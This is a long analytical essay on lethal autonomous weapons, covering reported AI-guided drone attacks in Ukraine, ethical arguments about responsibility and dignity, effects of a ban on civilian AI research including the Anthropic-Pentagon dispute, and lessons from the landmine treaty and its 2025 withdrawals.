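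Drone attacks on the Ukrainian city of Kherson show better than surveys do whether safety makes people more careful. Human Rights Watch counted at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured there by drones between 1 May and 16 December 2024, as Russian forces increasingly used small quadcopters against civilians. The operators worked from a distance and did not need to shoot in self-defence, yet they attacked civilians. This weakens Arkin's assumption that removing danger leads to restraint. It also weakens the case for a ban, because having a human decide did not protect the victims.

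### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city less than 20 km from the front, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators concluded that AI had controlled the drone at the end of its flight, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Meduza (2026). Operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where software was supposed to choose the precise target, probably propane tanks.

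The drones examined after these attacks had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this does not prove that software selected the target, because a drone without antennas could follow a programmed route.

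The stronger evidence comes from a small Nvidia computer costing a few hundred dollars, whose contents were not encrypted. Experts found images of the terrain on it, which the drone could use to stay on course. They also said its code showed what kinds of objects the software had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

All of these investigators were Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The reporters photographed Nvidia computers in two other drones that had not exploded, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) treats the case as established. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst, was more careful. Rzeczpospolita reports her saying that, if the findings are confirmed, these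 would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) had already reported V2U attacks on groups of people, including at markets.

If the account is correct, the drone also missed. Rzeczpospolita reported that it struck the wall of a building beside the station. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software checked whether people were nearby. A machine without fear can hold its fire only if someone has programmed it to detect civilians and stop.

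A pilot with a live picture could have seen the three people and turned the drone away, although the attacks in Kherson are a reason not to assume a pilot would have done so. The more important decision came earlier, when somebody sent armed drones to a petrol station in a city. An army may lawfully attack a station that supplies enemy forces, but only after considering the civilians likely to be there, which nobody could do as this drone dived.

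The operators chose the station but the software had to find the tanks, so whether paragraph 25 covers the drone depends on which counts as its target. If the tanks were the target, the ICRC's proposal would also make the attack unlawful, because a propane tank is not military by nature.

### Who is responsible

In an earlier article, *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He imagines an aircraft that, without malfunctioning, bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It detects that they are surrendering and kills them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

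The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people. They also cannot predict everything it will do if it learns from experience. Sparrow compares blaming them with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish a commanding officer for what a weapon does if it really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders do not determine its choice. He accepts that officers are responsible when a weapon is merely inaccurate. An officer who orders artillery fire, for example, accepts the risk that some shells may land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do.

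The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine, but punishing it would require making it suffer in a way that mattered morally, which Sparrow did not expect to be possible for the foreseeable future. Child soldiers raise a similar problem because they are too independent for an adult commander to control fully but not mature enough to take full responsibility for what they do.

Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. Without that, he says, an army treats its enemies like vermin. Since nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths of the surrendering soldiers, he concludes that using such a machine would be wrong.

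Human Rights Watch makes a related legal argument. A crime normally requires both an act and a guilty state of mind, and a machine cannot have the second. Commanders can be liable if they knew or should have known that a subordinate would commit a crime and failed to prevent or punish it, but this rule is hard to apply when the subordinate is a machine, which cannot commit a crime. Suing the government or the manufacturer would rarely help either, because American law gives wide immunity to the government and to contractors who follow its specifications. Victims might receive compensation under a special scheme, but that would not establish anyone's guilt.

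The usual reply is that people remain responsible for the weapons they use. Arkin himself says that a human must always bear responsibility, since these machines are not moral agents. In Reason's *Killer Robots: Protectors of Human Rights?*, the legal scholar Duncan Hollis argues that states and their representatives could be accountable for unleashing such robots, just as they are for war crimes by their troops. Peter Margulies, a law professor, also supports holding commanders responsible. *Just War and Robots' Killings* offers a philosophical defence of the weapons, which tries to answer Sparrow from his own assumptions about individual rights rather than from the total number of lives saved.

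This reply is convincing for the weapons known to exist. Sparrow imagined an aircraft that acts for reasons of its own, and he conceded in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The Molniya is a much simpler case than his aircraft. If the Ukrainian findings are correct, people trained its software to attack propane tanks and other people sent it to a petrol station. A court might struggle to identify or arrest them, but it would not face a philosophical puzzle about whom to blame.

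When a weapon's software learns from examples, nobody can predict exactly which images it will misread. Suppose that in tests a weapon mistakes one tractor in 50 for a tank. An officer who releases it over farmland during the harvest has knowingly taken a serious risk with civilian lives, even without knowing which tractor it will hit. If nobody has tested the weapon in such conditions, releasing it there is reckless. In either case, the officer can fairly be held responsible for releasing the weapon, even without having controlled each strike.

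Criminal law may not cover such recklessness well enough, so Human Rights Watch has identified a real gap. States could narrow it by making whoever activates a weapon legally responsible for knowing how it behaves, and by prohibiting weapons whose behaviour is too unpredictable for anyone to know. They could still keep a radar-hunting drone whose behaviour is well understood.

The responsibility problem also arises with weapons that are not autonomous. Sparrow gives the example of a pilot who fires at an aircraft because an AI system has displayed it as hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but relies mostly on the software's judgement. A ban on autonomous weapons would still allow this arrangement.

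### Killing without a human decision

Asaro's objection would remain even if it were always clear whom to blame. He argues that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force, and that a human must review the decision even if the machine performs measurably better. He compares this with a trial. A computer might sort the guilty from the innocent quite accurately, but defendants have a right to question whether a rule fits their case and to have a person consider that question. Asaro thinks someone about to be killed is owed similar consideration, although in war the target has no chance to speak.

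Human Rights Watch bases its objection on human dignity. It argues that a machine should not decide to end a life because it cannot understand the value of a life or what it means to lose one. In a later report, it added that algorithms dehumanise their targets by reducing people to data points. In a 2015 survey that the organisation cites, 56% of 1,002 respondents from 54 countries opposed developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, most commonly because they thought humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Public opinion can matter in law, but the survey does not settle whether that opinion is correct.

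Opponents point out that other weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery crew fires at a map reference without knowing who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) concludes that the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is an illusion. Amanda Sharkey (2018) also notes that other weapons compromise human dignity and advises critics not to rely on dignity alone.

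The comparison with mines does not weaken the dignity argument much, because Sparrow condemned anti-personnel mines for the same reason in an earlier article, and most states have renounced them. Artillery is a harder case. Supporters can say that an officer decided to shell that place at that time, knowing something about who was likely to be there. But an officer who releases a drone against a tank column in a small area for ten minutes has made a fairly similar decision, while one who lets it search a whole province for a week has decided much less. How much the officer decides depends on how long and how widely the weapon may search, but a ban on every autonomous weapon would treat both cases the same.

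In a 2016 article, Sparrow defended the view that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, but he also found a weakness in it. The strongest version of the view treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a means by which an officer kills, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Sparrow still supported a prohibition because he thought that what people express by how they treat their enemies matters, even when convention partly determines what that treatment means. But conventions can change, so this is a less secure basis for a permanent ban than the claim that such killing is wrong in itself.

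Human approval also does not guarantee the consideration that Asaro wants. He says that an operator who must quickly approve a stream of targets may be "no better than an automaton". A proper decision needs time, training, relevant information and accountability. Many attacks with a human in the loop would not meet that standard, and a treaty that required only human approval would do little to protect anyone's dignity.

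The dignity objection is hardest to defend if following it would lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose that over a long campaign, autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 60 civilians and weapons under human control would wrongly kill 100. Asaro's principle would still forbid the autonomous weapons, and it would be hard to tell the families of the other 40 that a human decision made their deaths more respectful. If human operators could use the same software and reduce their number to 65, following the principle would mean five additional deaths instead of 40. Nobody has measured these numbers in a real war, so there is no demonstrated saving of lives to weigh against the moral objection, but its defenders should be ready to reconsider if such evidence appears.

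### Attacks on objects and attacks on people

These arguments have different force depending on what a weapon attacks.

| Target | Can it surrender? | Responsibility problem | Dignity objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | No | Only if the defence hits an aircraft or bystanders | None from the missile itself |
| Unattended military radar | No | Only for people nearby | Weak |
| Crewed tank or warship | Yes, but the signal may be hard to see | Serious if the weapon is unpredictable | Disputed |
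| Soldiers on foot | Yes, at any moment | Serious if the weapon is unpredictable | Strong |

Responsibility depends more on how predictable the weapon is than on whether its target is a person. A weapon that attacks radars could be highly unpredictable, while one that shoots at anything warm inside a sealed minefield might be quite predictable. In practice, though, objects are easier to describe reliably than people, because a type of radar has a known signal, while no shape or temperature distinguishes a soldier from a civilian with any reliability.

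People who otherwise agree are divided over whether a machine may select a crewed tank as a target. Asaro wants a human decision about the lives at stake in every use of lethal force, which would include attacks on crewed tanks. The ICRC's proposal would let a machine select a tank but not a person. The better reasons for this distinction are practical, since civilians rarely drive tanks and an enemy tank remains a lawful target in most circumstances. A weaker defence is that the weapon is looking for a military machine and does not assess anyone inside as a person, but the crew would still be killed with as little consideration as infantry would be.

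The dignity argument is strongest in law enforcement, outside war. *Autonomous weapon systems: a threat to human dignity?*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who called unmanned force in law enforcement an affront to human dignity. Police may normally kill only as a last resort to protect life, so they must judge what a particular person is doing, whereas soldiers may often attack an enemy simply for being a combatant. A ban negotiated under the CCW, which deals with armed conflict, might therefore not cover police use, where the argument applies best.

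Human Rights Watch rejected exemptions for narrow uses in 2016. It predicted that armies that bought autonomous weapons for use in deserts or under the sea would also use them elsewhere, as they had used cluster munitions in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Asaro thought a treaty could exempt borderline cases such as missile defences. Navies have used close-in guns on ships for decades without turning them into weapons for hunting people, which supports his view. Cheap drones are more like cluster munitions, because an army can change their software and send them anywhere. The Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, all of them bystanders, was apparently searching for an object.

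## Effects on civilian research and industry

The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia carried a small commercial Nvidia computer, and civilian robots use the same kind of computer. Some people therefore fear that a ban on autonomous weapons would also hold back useful technology. The risk is small if a treaty prohibits complete weapons, but much larger if it tries to control the software and chips inside them. Arms manufacturers would lose some sales either way.

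### What farms, rescue teams and weapons share

Three kinds of software do most of the work in an autonomous machine, whatever its job.

| Software | On a farm | In a rescue | In a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Follows the crop rows | Finds a way through a damaged building | Reaches the search area despite jamming |
| Image recognition | Tells weeds from crops | Spots a person in floodwater | Compares an object with a target profile |
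| Coordination | Shares a field among several machines | Shares a search area among drones | Shares a search area or targets among drones |

Most of the technology in autonomous weapons has civilian origins. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, point out that an armed ground vehicle could already find and fire on soldiers using methods developed for self-driving cars and computer vision. Stuart Russell, in an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says that a weapon is easier to design than a self-driving car because the car must not make any mistakes. Civilian engineers probably have little to learn from weapons research.

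Military money has helped the development of self-driving cars. In 2001 Congress told the Pentagon to make a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then held desert races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005, and some of the competitors went on to build Google's first self-driving cars. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have stopped those races, because they tested driving and did not involve targeting.

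### How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects chemistry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to solve a similar problem. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

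Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Under the convention, a plastics company may own tonnes of it, but an army that loads it into shells has a chemical weapon. The condition about quantities makes it harder to lie about the purpose. Thiodiglycol is used to make some inks and dyes and also mustard gas, so a small dye works with a warehouse full of it would have to explain why it needs so much. Russell gives the example of irritant chemicals, which the convention bans in war although police in many countries may use them.

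The Chemical Weapons Convention burdened civilian chemistry. Companies that make certain chemicals must report what they produce and sometimes admit inspectors. The convention also hampered laboratories that need tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on its strictest list, for tests. The original rules required 30 days' notice before anyone sent it abroad, which was impractical in an emergency. In 1999 states waived the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to five milligrams.

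These costs are modest for a large industry, which has grown a great deal since 1997. It might have grown anyway, but American chemical manufacturers lobbied for their country to join the convention, which they are unlikely to have done if they expected serious harm. They also had a commercial motive, because the convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined.

### A purpose test for software

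A treaty on autonomous weapons could allow all navigation, recognition and coordination software unless somebody intends it for a prohibited weapon. A condition on quantities would not work, because anyone can copy a program ten thousand times at almost no cost and there is no equivalent of inspecting a chemical plant. The purpose of software can also be ambiguous, since a program that recognises propane tanks could help a company inspect fuel depots or help a drone attack them.

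The purpose of software is much clearer once somebody connects it to a warhead. Training data can also indicate the purpose, since a large collection of labelled thermal images of soldiers has few civilian uses. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect that the quality of military datasets will limit these weapons more than access to algorithms will. They recommend regulating weapons research and military datasets, and leaving civilian hardware and general AI models alone.

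In the United Nations transcript, the Chair reads paragraph 25 as testing only a system's capability, not its purpose. The definition still covers only weapons, so a civilian machine such as a weeding robot stays outside it until somebody arms it, even though almost any drone could be turned into a weapon.

A treaty could judge complete weapons by their capability, which would avoid the loophole in China's proposal, and separate components by their intended purpose, which would protect farmers and rescue teams.

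Restricting components regardless of purpose would do much more damage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of the V-Bat, an American military drone that can fly in swarms. Its computer performs 100 trillion operations a second, while the American export controls of 2023 applied to chips that perform 4,800 trillion or more. To control the V-Bat's chip, a government would have to set a threshold 48 times lower, which would also restrict the chips in ordinary robots.

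### Whether a ban would protect open research

In July 2015, 4,667 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, which left room for missile defences. According to Russell, they included almost all the leaders of the field. Nearly 27,000 other people also signed.

The signatories compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building weapons and who broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. They wrote that most AI researchers similarly did not want others to tarnish their field. They feared that AI weapons could cause a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits.

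The people who signed the letter were well placed to judge whether a ban would harm their own work, so the letter is useful evidence. But they gave up very little by signing, and chemists had an easier case to make because a finished nerve agent has almost no civilian use, whereas most of the software in an autonomous weapon is useful elsewhere.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also think the weapons themselves are the greater danger to research. If armies come to depend on autonomous weapons, machine learning becomes a defence technology that governments want to keep from their rivals. Governments may then censor publications, refuse visas to foreign scientists, or restrict researchers' travel, as some countries did with nuclear scientists. They may also steer university funding towards military topics.

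By 2024, the United States had barred some Chinese researchers and blacklisted several Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons. Such measures can backfire. Early in the Cold War, the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who then became the father of China's rocket programme.

Governments also guard AI for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's Mythos model a separate national security matter because it can find and fix weaknesses in software, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That concern would remain under a ban, so a ban would probably relieve pressure on open research only a little.

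Simmons-Edler and colleagues also predicted that governments would press civilian AI companies to do military work. Events in 2026 bore this out.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is the American company that makes Claude, a large language model. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

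Anthropic's main objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might be critical for national defence, but that today's leading AI systems could not safely run them.

According to the undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that the company's concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security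 and essential.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Agencies that don't build weapons, including the Treasury, the health department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, cut off access to Claude.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The appeals court saw no contradiction between the rulings, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary",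 while the one in Washington covers "any person" and does not require a bad motive.

The judges also differed over how much control Anthropic had over the military's use of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were only contractual, and that the company could not see how the military used Claude or change the model once it was deployed. The Washington majority stressed that Anthropic could train Claude to refuse tasks, and thought a defence system that relied on Claude might fail to engage a target, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported.

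On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The exclusion still stands, and Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities.

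The Pentagon does not seem to have lost any autonomous weapons over this. In April the Congressional Research Service noted that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading AI model, in such weapons. The Pentagon did lose a tool it had used for intelligence analysis and planning.

### When companies set the limits

A company's limit covers only its own products, and the company can change it. OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses in early 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July 2026 that its Pentagon contracts did not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons. As written, this is close to the limit that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for demanding. The safeguards may be weaker in practice, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei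 suggested when he called an earlier version "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

The Pentagon has a reasonable complaint too. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. No commander wants to discover during a battle that the software won't carry out an order. But an army can avoid this by choosing another supplier beforehand, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The wider penalties went well beyond switching suppliers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that contractors would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

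An American law prohibiting fully autonomous weapons could have prevented much of this dispute. "All lawful uses" would not have included them, so Anthropic could have accepted that part of the contract. Its competitors would have faced the same limit, and nobody could have accused a company of vetoing military decisions.

Congress has not passed such a law. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to bar weapons that can kill without human authorisation, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). The same month, a House amendment to protect companies that limit the use of their products failed along party lines.

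In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would require operators to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets. But the committee largely endorsed the use of autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared. If the Senate's version became law, a company that refused to supply fully autonomous weapons could be in the same position as Anthropic.

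### Lost research and lost arms sales

A ban on complete weapons would require stopping only research on making weapons select and attack targets by themselves. Even some of that work could continue for civilian purposes. For example, software that finds camouflaged vehicles might also find a crashed aircraft under trees.

Arms manufacturers could lose much more. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a survey that found at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. Companies could still sell models that let an operator choose the target, but they could no longer charge extra for an autonomous mode. The Harpy might have no lawful market under a blanket ban. Turkey, which exports armed drones, had a commercial reason to insist in Geneva that the talks should not affect legitimate industry.

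The amount of money at stake is hard to estimate. Senator Joni Ernst said at a hearing in May that the Pentagon wanted $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 fiscal year, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Much of that could go to drones that a ban would still allow. If a ban did save money, the Pentagon could spend it on other weapons, often from the same companies.

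## What earlier weapons bans cost the states that joined

Any estimate of what states would lose by banning autonomous weapons is partly a guess about future wars. But states have given up other weapons, and a few have since reversed that decision. The closest precedent is the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, a weapon the ICRC counts as autonomous.

### The military case for mines and the 1996 study

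An anti-personnel mine contains 10 to 250 grams of explosive and goes off when someone steps on it or pulls a tripwire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, armies use mines to protect their troops from an advancing enemy, or to steer the enemy to where the defenders' guns can hit them. They also lay anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines so that enemy engineers can't safely lift the larger mines by hand. In the 1990s an anti-personnel mine could cost as little as $3.

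In January 1994, a panel of military experts consulted by the ICRC agreed unanimously that anti-personnel mines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. The ICRC still endorsed a total ban the next month. It then commissioned a study of how mines had performed, written mainly by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance. *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996) considered 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which the mines had played a major role in the outcome.

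In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition reported few casualties, if any, from the estimated nine million mines that Iraq had laid in Kuwait. American planners expected one infantry division to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, and it took two hours. In Rhodesia, infiltrators with shovels crossed a 25-metre belt of border mines in about two hours. The army widened the belt to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, but people still got through. Mines also killed and injured the soldiers who had laid them, notably in Korea.

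The study has weaknesses. It used only open sources, and the ICRC had made up its mind before commissioning it. A new panel of officers endorsed the conclusions unanimously, but the 1994 panel had unanimously taken the opposite view. The study's test was whether mines decide wars, which hardly any single weapon does. A minefield that delays an attack by an hour may still be worth having. General Sir Hugh Beach, whom the study quotes, made a more careful case to the British parliament, arguing that anti-personnel mines made anti-tank minefields slightly more useful, but not by enough to justify the suffering they caused.

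Ten officers from eight countries, including Ukraine and the United States, reviewed the study *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?* in 2004. They reaffirmed it and called the use of anti-personnel mines unjustifiable under any circumstances, according to a later ICRC note with the same title.

The study argued that the mines had lost much of their value because attackers increasingly rode in armoured vehicles, an argument that became important later. It also cited a 1994 analysis for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which found that mines would be highly valuable only under demanding assumptions, including that enemy infantry would dismount and attack on foot. The institute doubted that future wars would meet those assumptions.

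### How states reached a ban outside the CCW

The CCW's parties met in the autumn of 1995 to tighten their existing rules on mines. Many governments argued that their mines already complied, or wanted the new rules worded so that they would. The conference ended in May 1996 with some technical restrictions and no ban.

In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 and sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block the text. The United States asked for an exemption for mines in Korea, among other changes, and refused to sign when it didn't get them. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, a brief for an Estonian defence think tank, count 122 signatories that December. China, Russia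 and the United States have never joined.

The treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, so armies could keep the type whose military value even the ICRC's study acknowledged. The treaty now has 162 parties, and 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor.

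### What armies used instead

The easiest substitute for antipersonnel mines was the Claymore, which many armies already had. It sprays metal fragments in one direction. A soldier can fire it on seeing a target, or can attach a tripwire so that the victim sets it off. The Ottawa Convention forbids only its use with a tripwire.

South Africa had gone further during its border wars, with a system that seemed likely to catch more intruders than a minefield and kill fewer bystanders. Harmless sensors detected anyone crossing the border, and a soldier in an armoured post decided whether to fire Claymore-type munitions mounted six metres above the ground. Vernon Joynt, of the South African company Mechem, told the ICRC that the system had caused no accidental deaths or civilian casualties. The 1996 study estimated that an infiltrator had only about a 10% chance of stepping on a mine in a minefield,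 but was almost certain to trip a continuous sensor.

This in effect replaces a very crude autonomous weapon with one that has a human in the loop. The change had a drawback, because a mine needs no sentry and no working cable. Barbed wire covered by gunfire can delay infantry about as well as mines do, but it takes a lot of labour to put up. American and British army studies had found no obvious replacement for the mine.

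Some governments joined the landmine ban before they knew what they were giving up. In *Historical Uses Study*, written for Canada's defence department almost two years after Canada signed, Friesen (1999) was still trying to determine how removing the mines would affect land operations. Finland and Poland waited until 2012 to join, wanting first to be sure that their forces had viable alternatives, according to the European Leadership Network's *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk*. Finland had destroyed its million mines by August 2015, and Poland had destroyed a slightly larger stock by April 2016.

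### Five countries leave the treaty

In 2025 both countries decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which requires six months' notice, as did Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes these as the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

| Country | Notice | Withdrawal took effect | Plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Lay them only if fighting starts |
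| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Buy one million |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Buy almost 15 million |

The dates of notice come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). China Daily's *Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania officially withdraw from mine ban treaty* (2025) and Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026) reported when the first four withdrawals took effect.

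All five governments gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Ukraine's legal position also mattered, because a state at war cannot leave the treaty until the war ends. Ukraine therefore announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend" the treaty instead, which Human Rights Watch considers unlawful. It has since made and used anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed ones and others dropped by drones, as The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reported. Delval and Rogers think the other five left while they still lawfully could. If so, the rule against leaving during a war encouraged them to leave while they were at peace.

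None of the five appears to have laid anti-personnel mines yet. The Landmine Monitor published in November 2026 lists Ukraine, Russia, Iran, Myanmar and North Korea as users, but none of the countries that left. Finland will train with inert devices in peacetime and hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. LB.ua reported that the full order would arrive only in the 2030s.

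Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said in February that his country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours of a threat, according to The Straits Times' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026). Poland had destroyed its old stock ten years earlier, and the Landmine Monitor expected that new production might start at the end of 2026, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Tusk was therefore probably describing a future capability.

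Finland's order gives a rough idea of what membership cost it. The new mines will cost about €100 million and roughly match the number it held before joining. At three mines per metre, the density the 1996 study took as traditional, a million would cover about 330 km, a quarter of Finland's border with Russia. The wait is a bigger disadvantage than the expense, since Finland would have few or no mines if a war began before the deliveries.

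The Polish figures are harder to interpret. Fifteen million mines would cover Poland's 800 km eastern border at six times the traditional density. But in December 2025 the state-owned manufacturer Belma expected Poland to need only five to six million mines of all types, according to The Independent's *Poland ready to lay mines for ‘East Shield’ amid Russian threat* (2026). Polish officials have also talked about exports, which may explain part of the difference.

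### Whether the five countries needed mines

These withdrawals are the strongest evidence that states can come to believe a ban gives up too much. The five had joined voluntarily, and those with stockpiles had destroyed them. Embree and Groves (2025), in *Facing Russia’s Threat, European Nations Reject Landmine Ban*, blame the withdrawals on the treaty's basis in optimism about a lasting peace. Groves had argued against a ban on autonomous weapons ten years earlier. Wood (2025), in *Embrace Poland and the Baltic States for Embracing Anti-Personnel Mines*, thinks that mines on Europe's eastern edge could prevent a war.

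*Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, examines why Finland changed its mind. It mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States and Finland's population and economy, but gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. Russian infantry there have often attacked on foot in small groups. Such attacks are close to the condition the Institute for Defense Analyses thought unlikely in 1994, and they undermine one of the main reasons for thinking the mines obsolete.

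Critics of the withdrawals reply that nobody had tested whether they were needed. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* (2025) describes the decisions as more a signal of resolve than a new means of defence. The five countries had held little public discussion of how or where their forces would use mines, and none of how they would keep civilians away from them. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, about 84% of them civilians.

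The best-known evidence from Ukraine does not settle how much states lose militarily by giving up anti-personnel mines. Dense Russian minefields helped to blunt the Ukrainian offensive of 2023, a point Delval and Rogers emphasize. But their military discussion covers landmines in general, including the anti-vehicle mines that treaty members may keep, and does not separate what each type contributed. In 1996 the ICRC had complained that hardly anyone had studied their separate effects.

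In *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare*, Tollefsen and Evans (2025) of the ICRC argue that new technology and the realities of modern war have made anti-personnel mines much less relevant. Their colleagues Droege and Brehm (2025), in *Anti-personnel mines*, find that the usual justifications for the mines ignore what happens on battlefields. In Ukraine, drones that spot and attack soldiers on foot now serve some of the same purposes as minefields. But Ukraine still lays mines while using huge numbers of drones, so its commanders evidently don't regard drones as a full replacement for mines. When the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines in November 2024, OpenCanada took the decision as a sign that the mines were still useful.

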